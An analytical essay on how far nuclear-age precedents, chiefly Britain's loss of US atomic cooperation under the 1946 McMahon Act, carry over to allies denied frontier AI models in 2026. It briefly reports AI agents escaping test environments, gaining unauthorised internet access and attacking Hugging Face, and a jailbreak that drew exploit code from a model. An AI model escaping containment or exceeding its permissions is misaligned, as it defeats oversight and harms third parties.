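# Where nuclear precedents for middle-power influence fail to transfer to frontier AI

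## What junior partners gained in the nuclear age, and how to test whether it transfers

The United States built and used the first nuclear weapons in 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own four years later. Through the Cold War these two states held nearly all the world's warheads and made most of the important decisions about them. Britain, France, Japan, South Korea and Canada had substantial economic and technical strength but could not match either superpower. Such states are middle powers, and a middle power that depends on an allied dominant state for part of a technology is a junior partner. Several junior partners still gained technical information, materials, protection or a voice in negotiations.

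A similar ranking of states has formed around frontier models, the AI models at or near the highest general capability at a given date. The United States and China lead, and most other governments rely on foreign firms for access. In 2026 Washington withheld frontier models from allies, so how a junior partner can respond is now a practical question. Britain faced a comparable refusal in 1946, which makes nuclear history an obvious place to look for an answer. But private firms build frontier AI, run it on commercially traded chips, and in some cases publish the finished model for anyone to download. None of this was true of the bomb, so a method that worked for Britain then may not work now.

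### Building a bomb and building a model

A nuclear weapon starts with fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Less than one per cent of natural uranium is the isotope that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, so a state needs an enrichment plant to raise that share, to above 90 per cent for weapons (Afina and Lewis, 2023, *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*). Plutonium forms in the fuel of a running reactor, and a reprocessing plant separates it from the spent fuel. Afina and Lewis stress that nobody can build a bomb without these materials, and that the materials leave measurable signatures, so inspectors can detect secret work from minute traces. Designers then have to work out how to bring the material together fast enough to explode, and a test shows whether they have succeeded. The weapon also needs an aircraft or a missile to carry it.

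Governments controlled all of these stages. In 1946, the US Congress passed the McMahon Act, which gave a federal commission ownership of all fissionable material (Vermeer 2024, *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*). Governments still develop, maintain and guard the weapons themselves. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, describes illicit exceptions as notorious but rare.

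*AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) treats advanced chips as AI's counterpart to fissile material, because frontier models can't be built without them, and estimates that the United States and China together account for more than two-thirds of the world's computing power. Private companies design, make and sell the chips, under export rules that governments set. To train a model, a developer gathers a very large body of text, code and images. The model predicts pieces of this data, and software adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the errors. Engineers call this processing compute and count it in floating-point operations (FLOP). Anyone who has the trained weights and enough hardware can run the model, and copying the weights is in principle no harder than copying any other large file.

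Because weights are so easy to copy, most frontier developers keep them on servers they control and charge for access, so a customer abroad receives the model's answers but never the model. The firm can end the service, and its home government, which has legal authority over it, may be able to make it do so. Firms sometimes grant an outside body pre-release access, which is permission to test a model before it goes on sale. Other developers publish the weights. Anyone with enough hardware can then run and alter such an open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall it.

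Firms are therefore involved at nearly every stage, whereas in the nuclear case governments were. Klyman and Piliero report that in 2023 firms built 51 notable machine learning models and governments built two. In *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, Poneman (2024) contrasts AI with the Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb programme, saying that AI's main actors, intellectual property and investment are in the private sector.

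### The routes to influence

Middle powers and other secondary states gained influence over nuclear technology in several ways. Some signed access agreements, as Britain did at Quebec in 1943 when it combined its bomb research with the American programme. Some built their own weapons, as Britain and France had done by the time of their first tests in 1952 and 1960. Some had expertise that Washington wanted, as Britain did in the scientists it sent to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first bombs. Belgium held a chokepoint (a stage of production that few actors control and others cannot bypass) through the uranium in its Congo colony. Other states renounced the bomb in return for protection or civil nuclear technology. States with little leverage alone formed coalitions, for instance to agree common rules for nuclear exports. Through treaties, above all the Non-Proliferation Treaty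 (NPT) of 1968, states without the bomb obtained a promise of eventual disarmament from the states that had it.

These gains were not secure, because the dominant state could cut off access that a junior partner had or expected. Congress did this to Britain with the McMahon Act, three years after the Quebec Agreement.

### The test of transfer

A nuclear precedent transfers to AI only if the conditions that produced its outcome also hold for AI. People tend to remember the outcome, but that alone is of little use to a government that wants to repeat it. The test is to identify what the junior partner gained and what conditions that depended on, then check each condition against current evidence about AI. Each answer should be dated, because conditions in AI change within months.

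According to an essay in *Foreign Affairs* that Minval Politika reposted in Russian in 2026, South Korea and Taiwan gave up early nuclear weapons programmes under intense American pressure. Washington offered alliance guarantees and access to markets, and threatened to end military support if they refused. South Korea gave up the bomb and kept its American guarantee. That outcome depended on at least two conditions: Washington feared a South Korean bomb enough to make concessions to prevent one, and the American government itself owned most of what it offered or threatened to withdraw.

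Suppose that South Korea now offered to abandon a sovereign model, one that it could train, run and change without another state's permission, in return for guaranteed access to American frontier models. The United States would have much less to fear from that model than from a South Korean bomb. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that a first bomb has binary value, because even a crude one changes a state's standing, whereas the strategic value of AI is continuous. A national model some way behind the best would add only a little to the capability already available worldwide. Klyman and Piliero noted in 2024 that many models just one generation behind the leaders were free to download, so South Korea's renunciation would keep little out of circulation. The American government would also only partly control the access it was guaranteeing,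 because it can promise not to block access but a private firm supplies the model.

So the precedent gives Seoul little reason to expect anything in return for stopping. Seoul might still get access for other reasons. For example, South Korea makes chips that AI developers need and might use them to bargain, but that argument would rest on the precedent of Belgian uranium, which has its own conditions to check.

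### The dispute over the analogy

Scholars disagree about how far to take comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons. Critics usually start with the physical difference. Afina and Lewis argue that nuclear-style safeguards would not work for AI, because controlling special materials can physically prevent a state from acquiring the bomb, while AI is general-purpose software that becomes harder to contain as open-source models spread. Klyman and Piliero accept that both technologies depend on finite physical inputs, but think the important similarities end there. They would rather governments agree on conduct than try to contain the technology, and cite the American-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, which restricted how the two navies behaved near each other without limiting the ships themselves.

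One part of the critics' case has weakened since 2023, when Afina and Lewis saw no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk from AI. The *Foreign Affairs* essay refers to disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta that advanced models had left their test environments and gained unauthorised access to the internet. These incidents make it harder to call loss of control a purely theoretical worry, though they caused no large-scale damage and were far less serious than Hiroshima, which the essay treats as the kind of event that turns fear into political action.

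*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 scholarly works, is the fullest defence of the analogy. Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the open web for English-language articles, preprints and policy reports that joined AI to nuclear terms, then screened their titles, abstracts and introductions and followed up their reference lists. Hatz included works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain, but excluded those that did not engage enough with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations for AI, or argued for extending existing international law to particular AI applications such as weapons.

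Hatz sorts the works into four problem areas:

- The early development of a transformative technology. Several authors study the years around 1945, including the Baruch Plan, an American proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. Boudreaux and colleagues, in Hatz's summary, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to cement American dominance.
- International security and strategy. Authors adapt deterrence theory and the control of key inputs, and some warn that a club of advanced states would deepen the divide between members and everyone else.
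- International institutions and agreements. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites, is a frequent model. Most analyses also stress its limits, among them its trouble with enforcement and the difficulty of monitoring software that changes fast.
- Domestic safety regulation. Here the mood is more optimistic, and one proposal takes from nuclear power the rule that developers must show that certain risks stay below a threshold fixed in advance.

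Hatz's central finding is that much of this work does not need the two technologies to be alike. Scholars use nuclear history for its vocabulary of deterrence and stability, for warnings about what failed, and as evidence that governments once took radical proposals seriously. Hatz also counts it as a lesson when scholars discover that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. Hatz and the critics agree on most of the differences, including that AI is software developed mainly by firms, while nuclear weapons require physical material and were developed by states. They disagree about what those differences prove. The critics are concerned with transferring an institution or a policy, which does require close similarity, and Hatz concedes a good deal on that narrower question.

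The finding deserves some caution, because the selection rules favour it. They would have excluded a scholar who studied the nuclear record closely and drew no advice for AI from it. Among the 43 works, Ord points out that history offers no direct counterfactuals, and Zaidi and Dafoe point out that there is only one nuclear case to learn from. The test of transfer has the same weakness, since any list of conditions is a claim about what would have happened without them. None of Hatz's four areas is about junior partners, either. The literature deals mainly with the superpowers, international bodies and domestic regulators, so a state that is not a superpower has to work out its own position from material written for others.

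Vermeer, a physical scientist at the American research organisation RAND, asks instead which kinds of AI resemble which earlier technologies. He compares nuclear technology with the Internet, encryption products and genetic engineering on four characteristics.

| Technology | Does it endanger safety or security? | Does it have both civil and military uses? | Is it hard for newcomers to compete? | Can governments control something physical? |
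|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The Internet | No | Yes | Less so as time passed | Yes |
| Encryption | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Genetic engineering | Yes | Not as of the 1970s | No | Yes |

Vermeer concludes that parts of the nuclear model may suit AI if it poses serious risks, takes large resources to acquire and use, and relies on physical assets that governments can monitor. If the risks are small, he considers the Internet a better guide, with governments funding research and leaving most rules to private bodies. If the risks are large but almost anyone can enter the field, he prefers the example of genetic engineering, where researchers agreed on limits among themselves and public institutions turned them into guidelines. These conditions resemble the test of transfer in form, but they describe the technology, and a junior partner also has to consider its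 relationship with the supplier.

The encryption case may be more relevant to allies than Vermeer's brief treatment suggests. For about two decades, the American government classed encryption products as munitions and restricted exports of strong encryption. Motivated users abroad obtained it anyway, and there is some evidence that American software firms lost sales to foreign rivals. After a critical National Academies report in 1996, the government dismantled most of the controls within a few years. Lost sales had become an argument against the restrictions within the United States, whereas the McMahon Act affected no comparable exporters.

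In a newer critique, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) considers three parts of the analogy under-examined: command and control, safety, and the habit of calling AI development a new Manhattan Project, as the American energy secretary Chris Wright did in February 2025. An American president alone can order a nuclear launch, and Gibbons sees a parallel in the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, who decide when to release models that could eventually contribute to large-scale harm. But the president and the executives face different restraints. Voters choose the president, Congress can impeach, and officers can refuse an unlawful order, while the executives answer to investors and shareholders.

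Gibbons's War on the Rocks article then discusses surety, the Pentagon's term for keeping weapons safe, secure and under positive control. This conflicts with AI firms' dependence on wide and rapid distribution. As an example, Gibbons cites the July 2026 incident in which AI agents being tested at OpenAI escaped a sealed environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. Gibbons acknowledges that firms have begun to hold back some models, limiting the first release of one and delaying another, but considers these steps modest and wants binding rules for every developer. Hatz would probably class the argument as a cautionary lesson. The more immediate consequence for junior partners is that an ally that wants a say over a release now has to persuade a company as well as a government.

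Historians also complain that people who use the nuclear case often get it wrong. Klyman and Piliero write that hard lines separate peaceful from military nuclear work and that AI has none. Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, replies that most proliferation crises turned on opposing views of where the line was, and that states settled it through long political, legal and technical negotiation. Röhrlich, who has written a history of the IAEA, has the stronger argument. Klyman and Piliero say reprocessing has no peaceful purpose, yet France has reprocessed spent fuel for its civil reactors for decades. Physics made a line possible in the nuclear case, but diplomats still had to draw it, so the absence of an obvious line in AI today is weaker evidence against the comparison than it looks.

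Röhrlich also disputes that the shock of Hiroshima convinced leaders to stop the spread of the bomb. Several people who shaped the early nuclear order thought they could not prevent it, and the resulting rules were those that states would accept, which were not always the most reliable. The *Foreign Affairs* essay goes further and argues that the analogy overstates what nuclear institutions achieved, because much of what people credit to them came from superpower pressure, cost and luck. Röhrlich holds that history offers lessons but no blueprints. That is compatible with Hatz's position, but it also requires anyone who cites a precedent to get the nuclear conditions right before asking whether AI meets them.

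The practical advice in this debate is often meant for Washington. In their October podcast *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks, as it was with nuclear weapons. A middle power can follow that advice only in part, because most frontier developers are based in the United States.

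## How the McMahon Act ended British access to American atomic work

Britain had two written promises of atomic cooperation from an American president when Congress passed the McMahon Act in the summer of 1946, but the United States kept neither. The documents show that the American executive had started refusing British requests some months before the Act, and that Congress then made the refusal very hard to reverse. Clement Attlee, then prime minister, later blamed the Act for the end of cooperation.

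### The wartime promises

Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill signed the *Quebec Agreement* on 19 August 1943. According to its preamble, the two countries would get the bomb sooner if they pooled their scientists and resources, and it made no sense in wartime to build large plants on both sides of the Atlantic. The agreement has five articles and calls the project by its British code name, Tube Alloys.

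Under the first two articles, neither country would ever use the bomb against the other, or against anyone else without the other's consent. On paper, the second article gave Britain a veto over American use, and in July 1945 the British representative in Washington formally agreed to the bombing of Japan. The third article barred both countries from passing information about the project to third parties unless both agreed, so Britain could not share even its own findings with France without American permission.

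In the fourth article, Britain agreed to let the US president set the terms on which it would share in any postwar industrial or commercial advantages, because the United States carried most of the production burden. Churchill disclaimed any interest beyond what the president considered fair and just. He later told Parliament that he had been sure the United States would never find it worthwhile to keep a commercial monopoly (Hansard, 1954).

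The fifth article set up a Combined Policy Committee in Washington, with three American members, two British and one Canadian. Canada owed its seat to Churchill, who proposed it to the Canadian prime minister in a letter now in the University of Cambridge archive catalogue. The committee agreed the programme of work, allocated scarce materials and settled disputes over what the agreement meant, but the governments could overrule it. Three different rules governed information:

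- Committee members and their immediate technical advisers could exchange everything.
- Scientists working on the same research in the two countries could exchange their results fully.
- Information on the design, construction and operation of large plants would move only under ad hoc arrangements, where these helped to finish the project as early as possible.

So the agreement was weakest on how to build plants, the knowledge Britain would most need for its own programme after the war. Once the bomb existed, nobody could argue that sharing a plant design would help to finish it sooner.

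The second promise was much broader. On 19 September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill discussed the military and industrial uses of atomic energy at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the meeting, they then initialled an aide-mémoire recording their agreement. The text, also circulated as *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), provides that full collaboration for military and commercial purposes should continue after Japan's defeat "unless and until terminated by joint agreement". Read literally, the promise covered plants as well as research, and the United States could not end it alone.

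But it was a short paper between Roosevelt and Churchill, and Roosevelt died within seven months. American officials could not find his copy, which someone had put among naval papers. In a covering note reproduced in the official American edition, Churchill explains that the Air Ministry had photographed his own copy and flown it out.

### Why the promises failed

The new leaders at first seemed willing to continue. In Washington on 16 November 1945, Attlee, President Harry Truman and the Canadian prime minister, Mackenzie King, signed a memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation" in atomic energy, and asked the Combined Policy Committee to work out the details. Gordon Arneson, the State Department's atomic energy adviser, described what followed in *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a memorandum apparently written for the 1953 Bermuda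 Conference. The committee began drafting a replacement for the Quebec Agreement that would have the three countries exchange the information their programmes required, but two objections stopped the work.

The Americans had a legal objection to a new agreement with Britain. Article 102 of the United Nations Charter requires members to register their treaties, and the Americans thought a new agreement would have to be registered and might become public. That would have been awkward while the United States was proposing international control of atomic energy at the United Nations. They also had a strategic objection. Britain announced that it would build large reactors to make plutonium, and American officials doubted that they should help put such reactors in a country so exposed to attack.

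In April 1946 the British suggested avoiding Article 102 by simply recording the governments' cooperation in the committee's minutes. The American members refused, with Canadian support, saying that even a minute would change the basis of the Quebec Agreement and so need reporting. Attlee then telegraphed Truman, arguing that Britain had given up its own atomic projects during the war and was now entitled to help with them. He also complained that the Americans cooperated readily on raw materials, where they gained, but much less readily where Britain would benefit. Truman replied that "full and effective cooperation" meant basic scientific information. He said nobody had told him that the phrase covered designs for a plutonium plant, and that he had not signed the document on that understanding.

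This exchange weakens Attlee's 1954 claim to the House of Commons that the Truman administration had been fully prepared to honour the agreements but the Senate had prevented it. In Arneson's chronology, the administration refused Britain's most important request while the bill was still before Congress. Arneson was an American official summarising his own government's case, but he reports the British complaints at length, and nothing in his account suggests that Truman would have agreed if Congress had allowed it.

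Congress legislated without knowing what Roosevelt had promised, because both wartime agreements were secret executive documents and the administration did not show them to the Senate committee that drafted the Act. Few people in London knew of them either. *The Nuclear Certificate*, a history on the British Academy's website, recounts that Churchill refused to consult even the ministers in charge of the armed services, and that no Cabinet or Cabinet committee took part in nuclear decisions until Attlee's premiership. The British government published the Quebec text only in 1954, as a command paper listed in the UK Parliament's treaty record, *Articles of agreement governing collaboration*.

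A spy scandal broke while the bill was in committee. In February 1946 the Canadian government detained a group of suspected Soviet agents on evidence from Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk who had fled the Soviet embassy in Ottawa. In March British police arrested Alan Nunn May, a British physicist on the Canadian side of the project, who confessed to passing information to the Soviet Union. The committee rewrote the section of Senator Brien McMahon's original bill on the dissemination of information as a section on control of information, and Truman signed the bill on 1 August.

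Churchill believed that disclosing the Quebec Agreement would have saved British access. He showed the text to McMahon at the British Embassy in Washington on 8 January 1952 (the date he gave in Hansard, 14 April 1954). By his account, McMahon replied at once, "If we had seen this agreement there would have been no MacMahon Act." A few weeks later McMahon said publicly that his committee had not known the nature of the wartime agreements when it framed the law, and that Congress might now consider rethinking the situation.

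There is good reason to doubt the private remark. Churchill recalled it after McMahon had died, and McMahon's public statement was far more cautious. McMahon's conduct in 1948 also counts against it. That January the State Department told the congressional atomic energy committee, on which McMahon was the ranking Democrat, about the wartime clause on consent. By March, according to papers in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1948* (1976), he was proposing that countries receiving American aid for European recovery be required to ban exports, except to the United States, of any commodity that Washington itself prohibited from export on security grounds. Diplomats tried to talk him out of it. Earlier disclosure might have won Britain an exemption, but knowing about the promise did not make McMahon more generous to allies in 1948.

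Attlee also asked, in reply to Churchill, how he could have known that the American administration had kept its own senators uninformed. His colleague Herbert Morrison asked whether Attlee should have broken faith by publishing a secret agreement without the American government's consent. Churchill said that the agreement should at least have been circulated in confidence. But it was for the American administration to show it to Congress, and in 1946 the administration was trying to narrow its obligations to Britain.

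### What the Act made illegal

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* treated Britain and Canada, America's wartime partners, like any other foreign country. It barred the new Atomic Energy Commission from distributing fissionable material to foreign governments or licensing them to use atomic energy, and it barred anyone from exporting such material or helping to produce it abroad. The Commission also could not exchange information with other nations on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared by joint resolution that effective international safeguards existed.

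The most important term in the Act was "restricted data". Congress defined it as all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power. Such data stayed restricted unless the Commission decided it could safely be published. The definition applied regardless of who had done the work or whether an official had marked it secret, so even a university physicist with no government contract could produce restricted data.

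The penalties depended on intent. Anyone who disclosed restricted data in order to injure the United States faced death or life imprisonment, if the jury recommended it. Anyone who disclosed it "to secure an advantage to any foreign nation" faced up to twenty years in prison and a fine of $20,000. Anyone who only had reason to believe the data would be used in either way faced up to ten years and $10,000. An American engineer who gave a British colleague from the wartime project the drawings for a reactor's cooling system, hoping to save Britain a year's work, would have risked twenty years in prison despite meaning the United States no harm. The attorney general had to approve each prosecution personally. Congress abolished the death penalty for the offence in 1969, according to notes in the U.S. Code, but the category of restricted data remains in American law.

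Congress also defined which international arrangements could override the Act: a treaty approved by the Senate or an agreement "hereafter approved by the Congress". The Quebec Agreement and the Hyde Park paper met neither definition, since no legislature had approved them and they already existed. Under the same section, any provision of the Act would lapse where it conflicted with an arrangement that Congress approved later, so a president who wanted to restore British access could have sent Congress a treaty. Truman had already told Attlee how little he thought he had promised, and he did not send one.

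### The modus vivendi of January 1948

The Americans reopened talks in November 1947, mainly because they needed uranium ore that Britain held or had a claim to, but also because they wanted to get rid of the consent clause. The talks ended on 7 January 1948 with a modus vivendi, an informal arrangement for working together until the parties can agree on something permanent. The governments recorded it as a minute of the Combined Policy Committee, a form the American members had rejected in April 1946, so Article 102 had evidently not ruled it out. The form of the agreement gave much less trouble in 1948, when the United States wanted something from Britain.

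Robert Lovett reported the result to the congressional committee two weeks later in his *Statement by the Under Secretary of State* (1948). Britain had given up its right of consent over the bomb's use, along with the other political commitments in the wartime agreements. It had also accepted a division of uranium that strongly favoured the United States, although its negotiators had arrived with Cabinet instructions not to ship any of their stockpile. Lovett said they changed position after the Americans argued that nobody in the West could feel secure if American bomb production slowed. State Department planning papers show that officials had decided beforehand not to make European aid conditional on uranium, and not to offer any link between raw materials and information. The second decision hurt Britain, since ore was the best thing it had to trade for technical help.

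In return, the British kept the Combined Policy Committee and gained technical exchange in nine agreed areas. According to minutes in the State Department files, one of these was the design of certain natural-uranium reactors. The two countries also kept working together to detect foreign nuclear tests. Officials would judge each exchange by whether it promoted American national security under the terms of the Act. They seem to have relied on a gap in the Act, which expressly banned exchanges for industrial purposes but said less about exchanges for defence. Lovett assured the committee that "we stand to learn more than we give" and that the arrangement was heavily weighted towards the United States.

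Britain also escaped the fourth article of the Quebec Agreement, which had limited its atomic industry to terms the president considered fair. Churchill claimed in 1954 that Attlee's government had gained this freedom by giving up its share of military control. Attlee denied any such bargain, and Arneson's memorandum supports him. In early 1946, well before anyone asked Britain to give up its right of consent, negotiators had worked on an exchange of letters that would have lifted the industrial restrictions. None of the five American aims that Arneson lists for the 1947 talks concerns British industry.

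It is harder to say how much Britain lost by giving up the consent clause. Churchill thought it had lost a great deal, and according to Hansard for 8 April 1954 he would have applied the clause to the hydrogen bomb had it remained in force. But Congress had never approved the clause, and no British government could have enforced it against a president who decided to use the bomb. Its value lay in bargaining, because it embarrassed Washington, which badly wanted it removed. Britain gave it up for exchanges that proved disappointing. Arneson conceded that the United States had been more restrictive in them than the British would have liked, and he blamed the 1946 Act.

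### The partial reopening

Congress loosened the law twice in the next few years. In October 1951 it allowed the Commission to share restricted data with another country on raw materials, reactors and the production of fissionable material, but still not on weapon design. The commissioners first had to agree unanimously that sharing the data would substantially help American security.

The change did little for Britain. In his April 1954 speech, Churchill told the Commons that the first authoritative account of the American hydrogen test of November 1952 had come some fifteen months later, in a public speech in Chicago by Sterling Cole, the chairman of the congressional atomic energy committee. British newspapers had reported Cole's speech briefly, and some of what it disclosed astonished Churchill. A week later, he said that the American government was giving Britain such useful information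 as its law allowed (Hansard, 13 April 1954).

Four months after that, Congress replaced the 1946 statute with the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, which opens with a declaration that atomic energy has both peaceful and military applications. The government could now make formal agreements with other countries to cooperate on civil nuclear power. It could also give allies some military information for planning and training, such as the size, weight and effects of weapons, as long as this revealed nothing important about the design of the weapons' nuclear parts. Britain did not get access to weapon design until 1958, after it had built its own bombs.

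### What made the cutoff possible and lasting

Washington could cut Britain off because the government was the only lawful American supplier. The Atomic Energy Commission owned the country's fissionable material and every plant that could make enough of it for a bomb. It also took over the government's atomic patents and technical information. Congress revoked private patents on inventions useful only for producing fissionable material or for weapons, and compensated the owners.

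The cutoff also depended on the knowledge being something a government could keep secret. Much of what Britain lacked was experience of building and running large plants, and the people with that experience worked at guarded American sites. The Act could not take back what British scientists remembered from their wartime work, but it was much more effective at withholding what Americans learned after 1946, including their test results.

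The statute explains why the refusal lasted so long. Truman could have changed his mind about what he had promised Attlee, but once the Act was in force, changing the law required a majority in both houses of Congress. In 1954 Churchill thought many American officials and scientists wanted to exchange information with Britain and Canada, and President Dwight Eisenhower was asking Congress for more latitude. Even with this support, access could widen only through new legislation, as it did in 1951, 1954 and 1958.

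American businesses also lost no money from the refusal. In March 1948 Secretary of State George Marshall told the Belgian government, in a message printed in the State Department's 1948 volume, that "tremendous technical difficulties" still prevented industrial use of atomic energy on more than a token scale. American companies had no power stations to export, so they could not point to lost foreign sales, as critics of the encryption controls later did. Britain had to make its case through diplomats, and the best inducement they could offer was uranium.

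## How Washington withheld frontier models from allies in 2026

The United States withheld frontier models from its allies twice in 2026, both times without a vote in Congress. In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep its two newest models from all foreign nationals. In September the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to hold new models back from British government testers until American officials had reviewed them. The evidence for the June order is good, because journalists obtained the letters and Anthropic published an account. The evidence for the September request is weaker, because most of what reporters learned about it came from anonymous officials.

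### The directive of 12 June

On 2 June the White House published an executive order that invited developers to show the government their most capable models before anyone else saw them. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, participation was voluntary and a classified threshold determined which models the order covered. A week later Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

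On 12 June, three days after the release, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The letter barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence, including foreigners living in the United States and its own foreign employees. Lutnick also threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which draws on a copy that Bloomberg saw.

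The order took effect at once, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. It therefore switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. The letter arrived at 10:21 on a Friday night, British time. By the next day, a software company in Leeds whose product sent customers' questions to Fable 5 would have found that the product had stopped working. The company could have switched to Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model that the directive did not cover, and gone back to Fable 5 on 1 July. A competitor in Ohio would have lost Fable 5 for the same fortnight and could also have used Opus 4.8.

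Nobody disputes these events. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported the next day that a US official had confirmed that Commerce sent the letter. Bloomberg published the letter's text on 16 June, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog.

Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reported that Lutnick's legal ground for the order was the risk that foreign military intelligence services might obtain the models. He did not describe the facts behind it, so Anthropic had to infer them from conversations with officials. It concluded that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards. The source was a report by Amazon researchers, who had induced the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing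 how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic considered the finding minor. When it gave other models the same tasks, many less capable ones identified the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including Kimi K2.7 from a Chinese developer, could write the exploit code. If that is right, the order denied allies a model because of something a Chinese model could also do. But Anthropic had a strong interest in this result and tested only the behaviour in Amazon's report. It also describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, so an official could reasonably have worried about what a more thorough jailbreak would make possible.

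Dawn also quotes an unnamed person close to Anthropic as saying that the government had tested and approved Fable 5 before its release. If so, Commerce overruled another part of the government within three days. But the claim rests on that one source, and Anthropic itself said only that American officials, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had helped test the safeguards before launch. British testers were therefore still getting early access to Anthropic's models in June.

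### The legal basis and the doubts about it

Lutnick used what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter. Just Security explains that American law allows the Commerce Department to tell a company privately that it needs a licence for a particular activity, without first publishing a rule for the whole industry. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal authorities in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on exports that might reach military intelligence users in countries of concern, such as China and Russia.

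Mayer Brown doubts that either authority covers what Lutnick did. One reason is that the Act defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use another item, and Lutnick did not name any item for which Fable 5 was necessary. A January 2025 rule, which the Trump administration never enforced, had covered model weights, but Commerce had not previously treated a model itself as controlled technology.

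It is also doubtful that Anthropic was exporting anything, since its customers never held the weights. Commerce said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export, and those opinions were still on its website when Lutnick wrote. Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give Commerce power over remote access and would be unnecessary if the department already had that power.

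For an ally, the oddest feature is the geographical reach. The regulation deals with military intelligence in particular countries, but Lutnick applied it to every foreign person worldwide, so a British hospital needed a licence just as a Russian agency did. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities gave officials some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but it knows of no precedent for a worldwide licence requirement on that basis.

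Four members of the House of Representatives also asked Lutnick, in a letter dated 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026), whether he had followed the statute's requirements to consult other agencies and notify the public before controlling an emerging technology. They requested the technical evaluations behind the order and asked whether other models had the same capability and who in the administration could restore access.

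Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the directive struck down, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. The case might have settled some of this, but Commerce withdrew the directive early in the case, which made most of the relief the company sought unnecessary. Commerce could therefore use the same legal theory in another letter.

### How the controls came off

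Lutnick relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June he wrote that safeguards were now good enough for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 (Reddie, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, 2026). The exemption covered the organisations on a list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic described the listed organisations as American ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The controls still applied to Fable 5, and to Mythos 5 for everyone else. Lutnick reserved the right to change the scope again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

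On the same day, a second developer, which Mayer Brown does not name, also released models on the government's terms, as Anthropic had. At the government's request, it released the new models first to a small group of partners, after telling officials who they were. Axios reports that OpenAI had just been through government reviews that it called unsustainable.

Commerce fully withdrew the licence requirement for exports of the two models on 30 June. Lutnick announced the change on X, saying the department had reassessed the risk of diversion, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported. In his letter to Anthropic, which Frenkel and Swanson saw for the New York Times, he credited the company with steps taken "in close coordination with the US government". Anthropic had trained an additional safety filter that it says blocks the Amazon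 technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but also refuses more harmless coding requests.

Anthropic also promised to detect and address security risks proactively, according to DW, which cites a copy of the letter seen by Reuters. In its own announcement, the company said it would give American evaluators expanded early access to important new models and their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks quickly, and set aside staff and compute for joint research with the government. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*, by the law firm Spencer Fane, notes that the exact commitments remain undisclosed. It also quotes the letter's last paragraph, in which Lutnick kept the power to reimpose a licence if circumstances changed or "should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments".

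Allied governments had no part in settling these commitments to Washington. European leaders met Trump and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at the G7 summit in Evian in mid-June, while the models were still switched off, but RUSI reports that they did not discuss the directive. An ally could lose access because an American firm broke a commitment to the American government, without knowing beforehand what that commitment was.

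The legal ban lasted 18 days, from 12 to 30 June (Digital Policy Alert, *United States government adopted export control directive to suspend access*, 2026), but its withdrawal did not immediately restore foreign users' access. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic said on 30 June that it had restored Mythos 5, the more powerful model, to a set of American organisations and was still coordinating with the government over its other partners, domestic and foreign. An update the following day announced that access to both models had returned but did not mention foreign Glasswing partners, so some allied organisations may have waited longer for Mythos 5.

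### The September request

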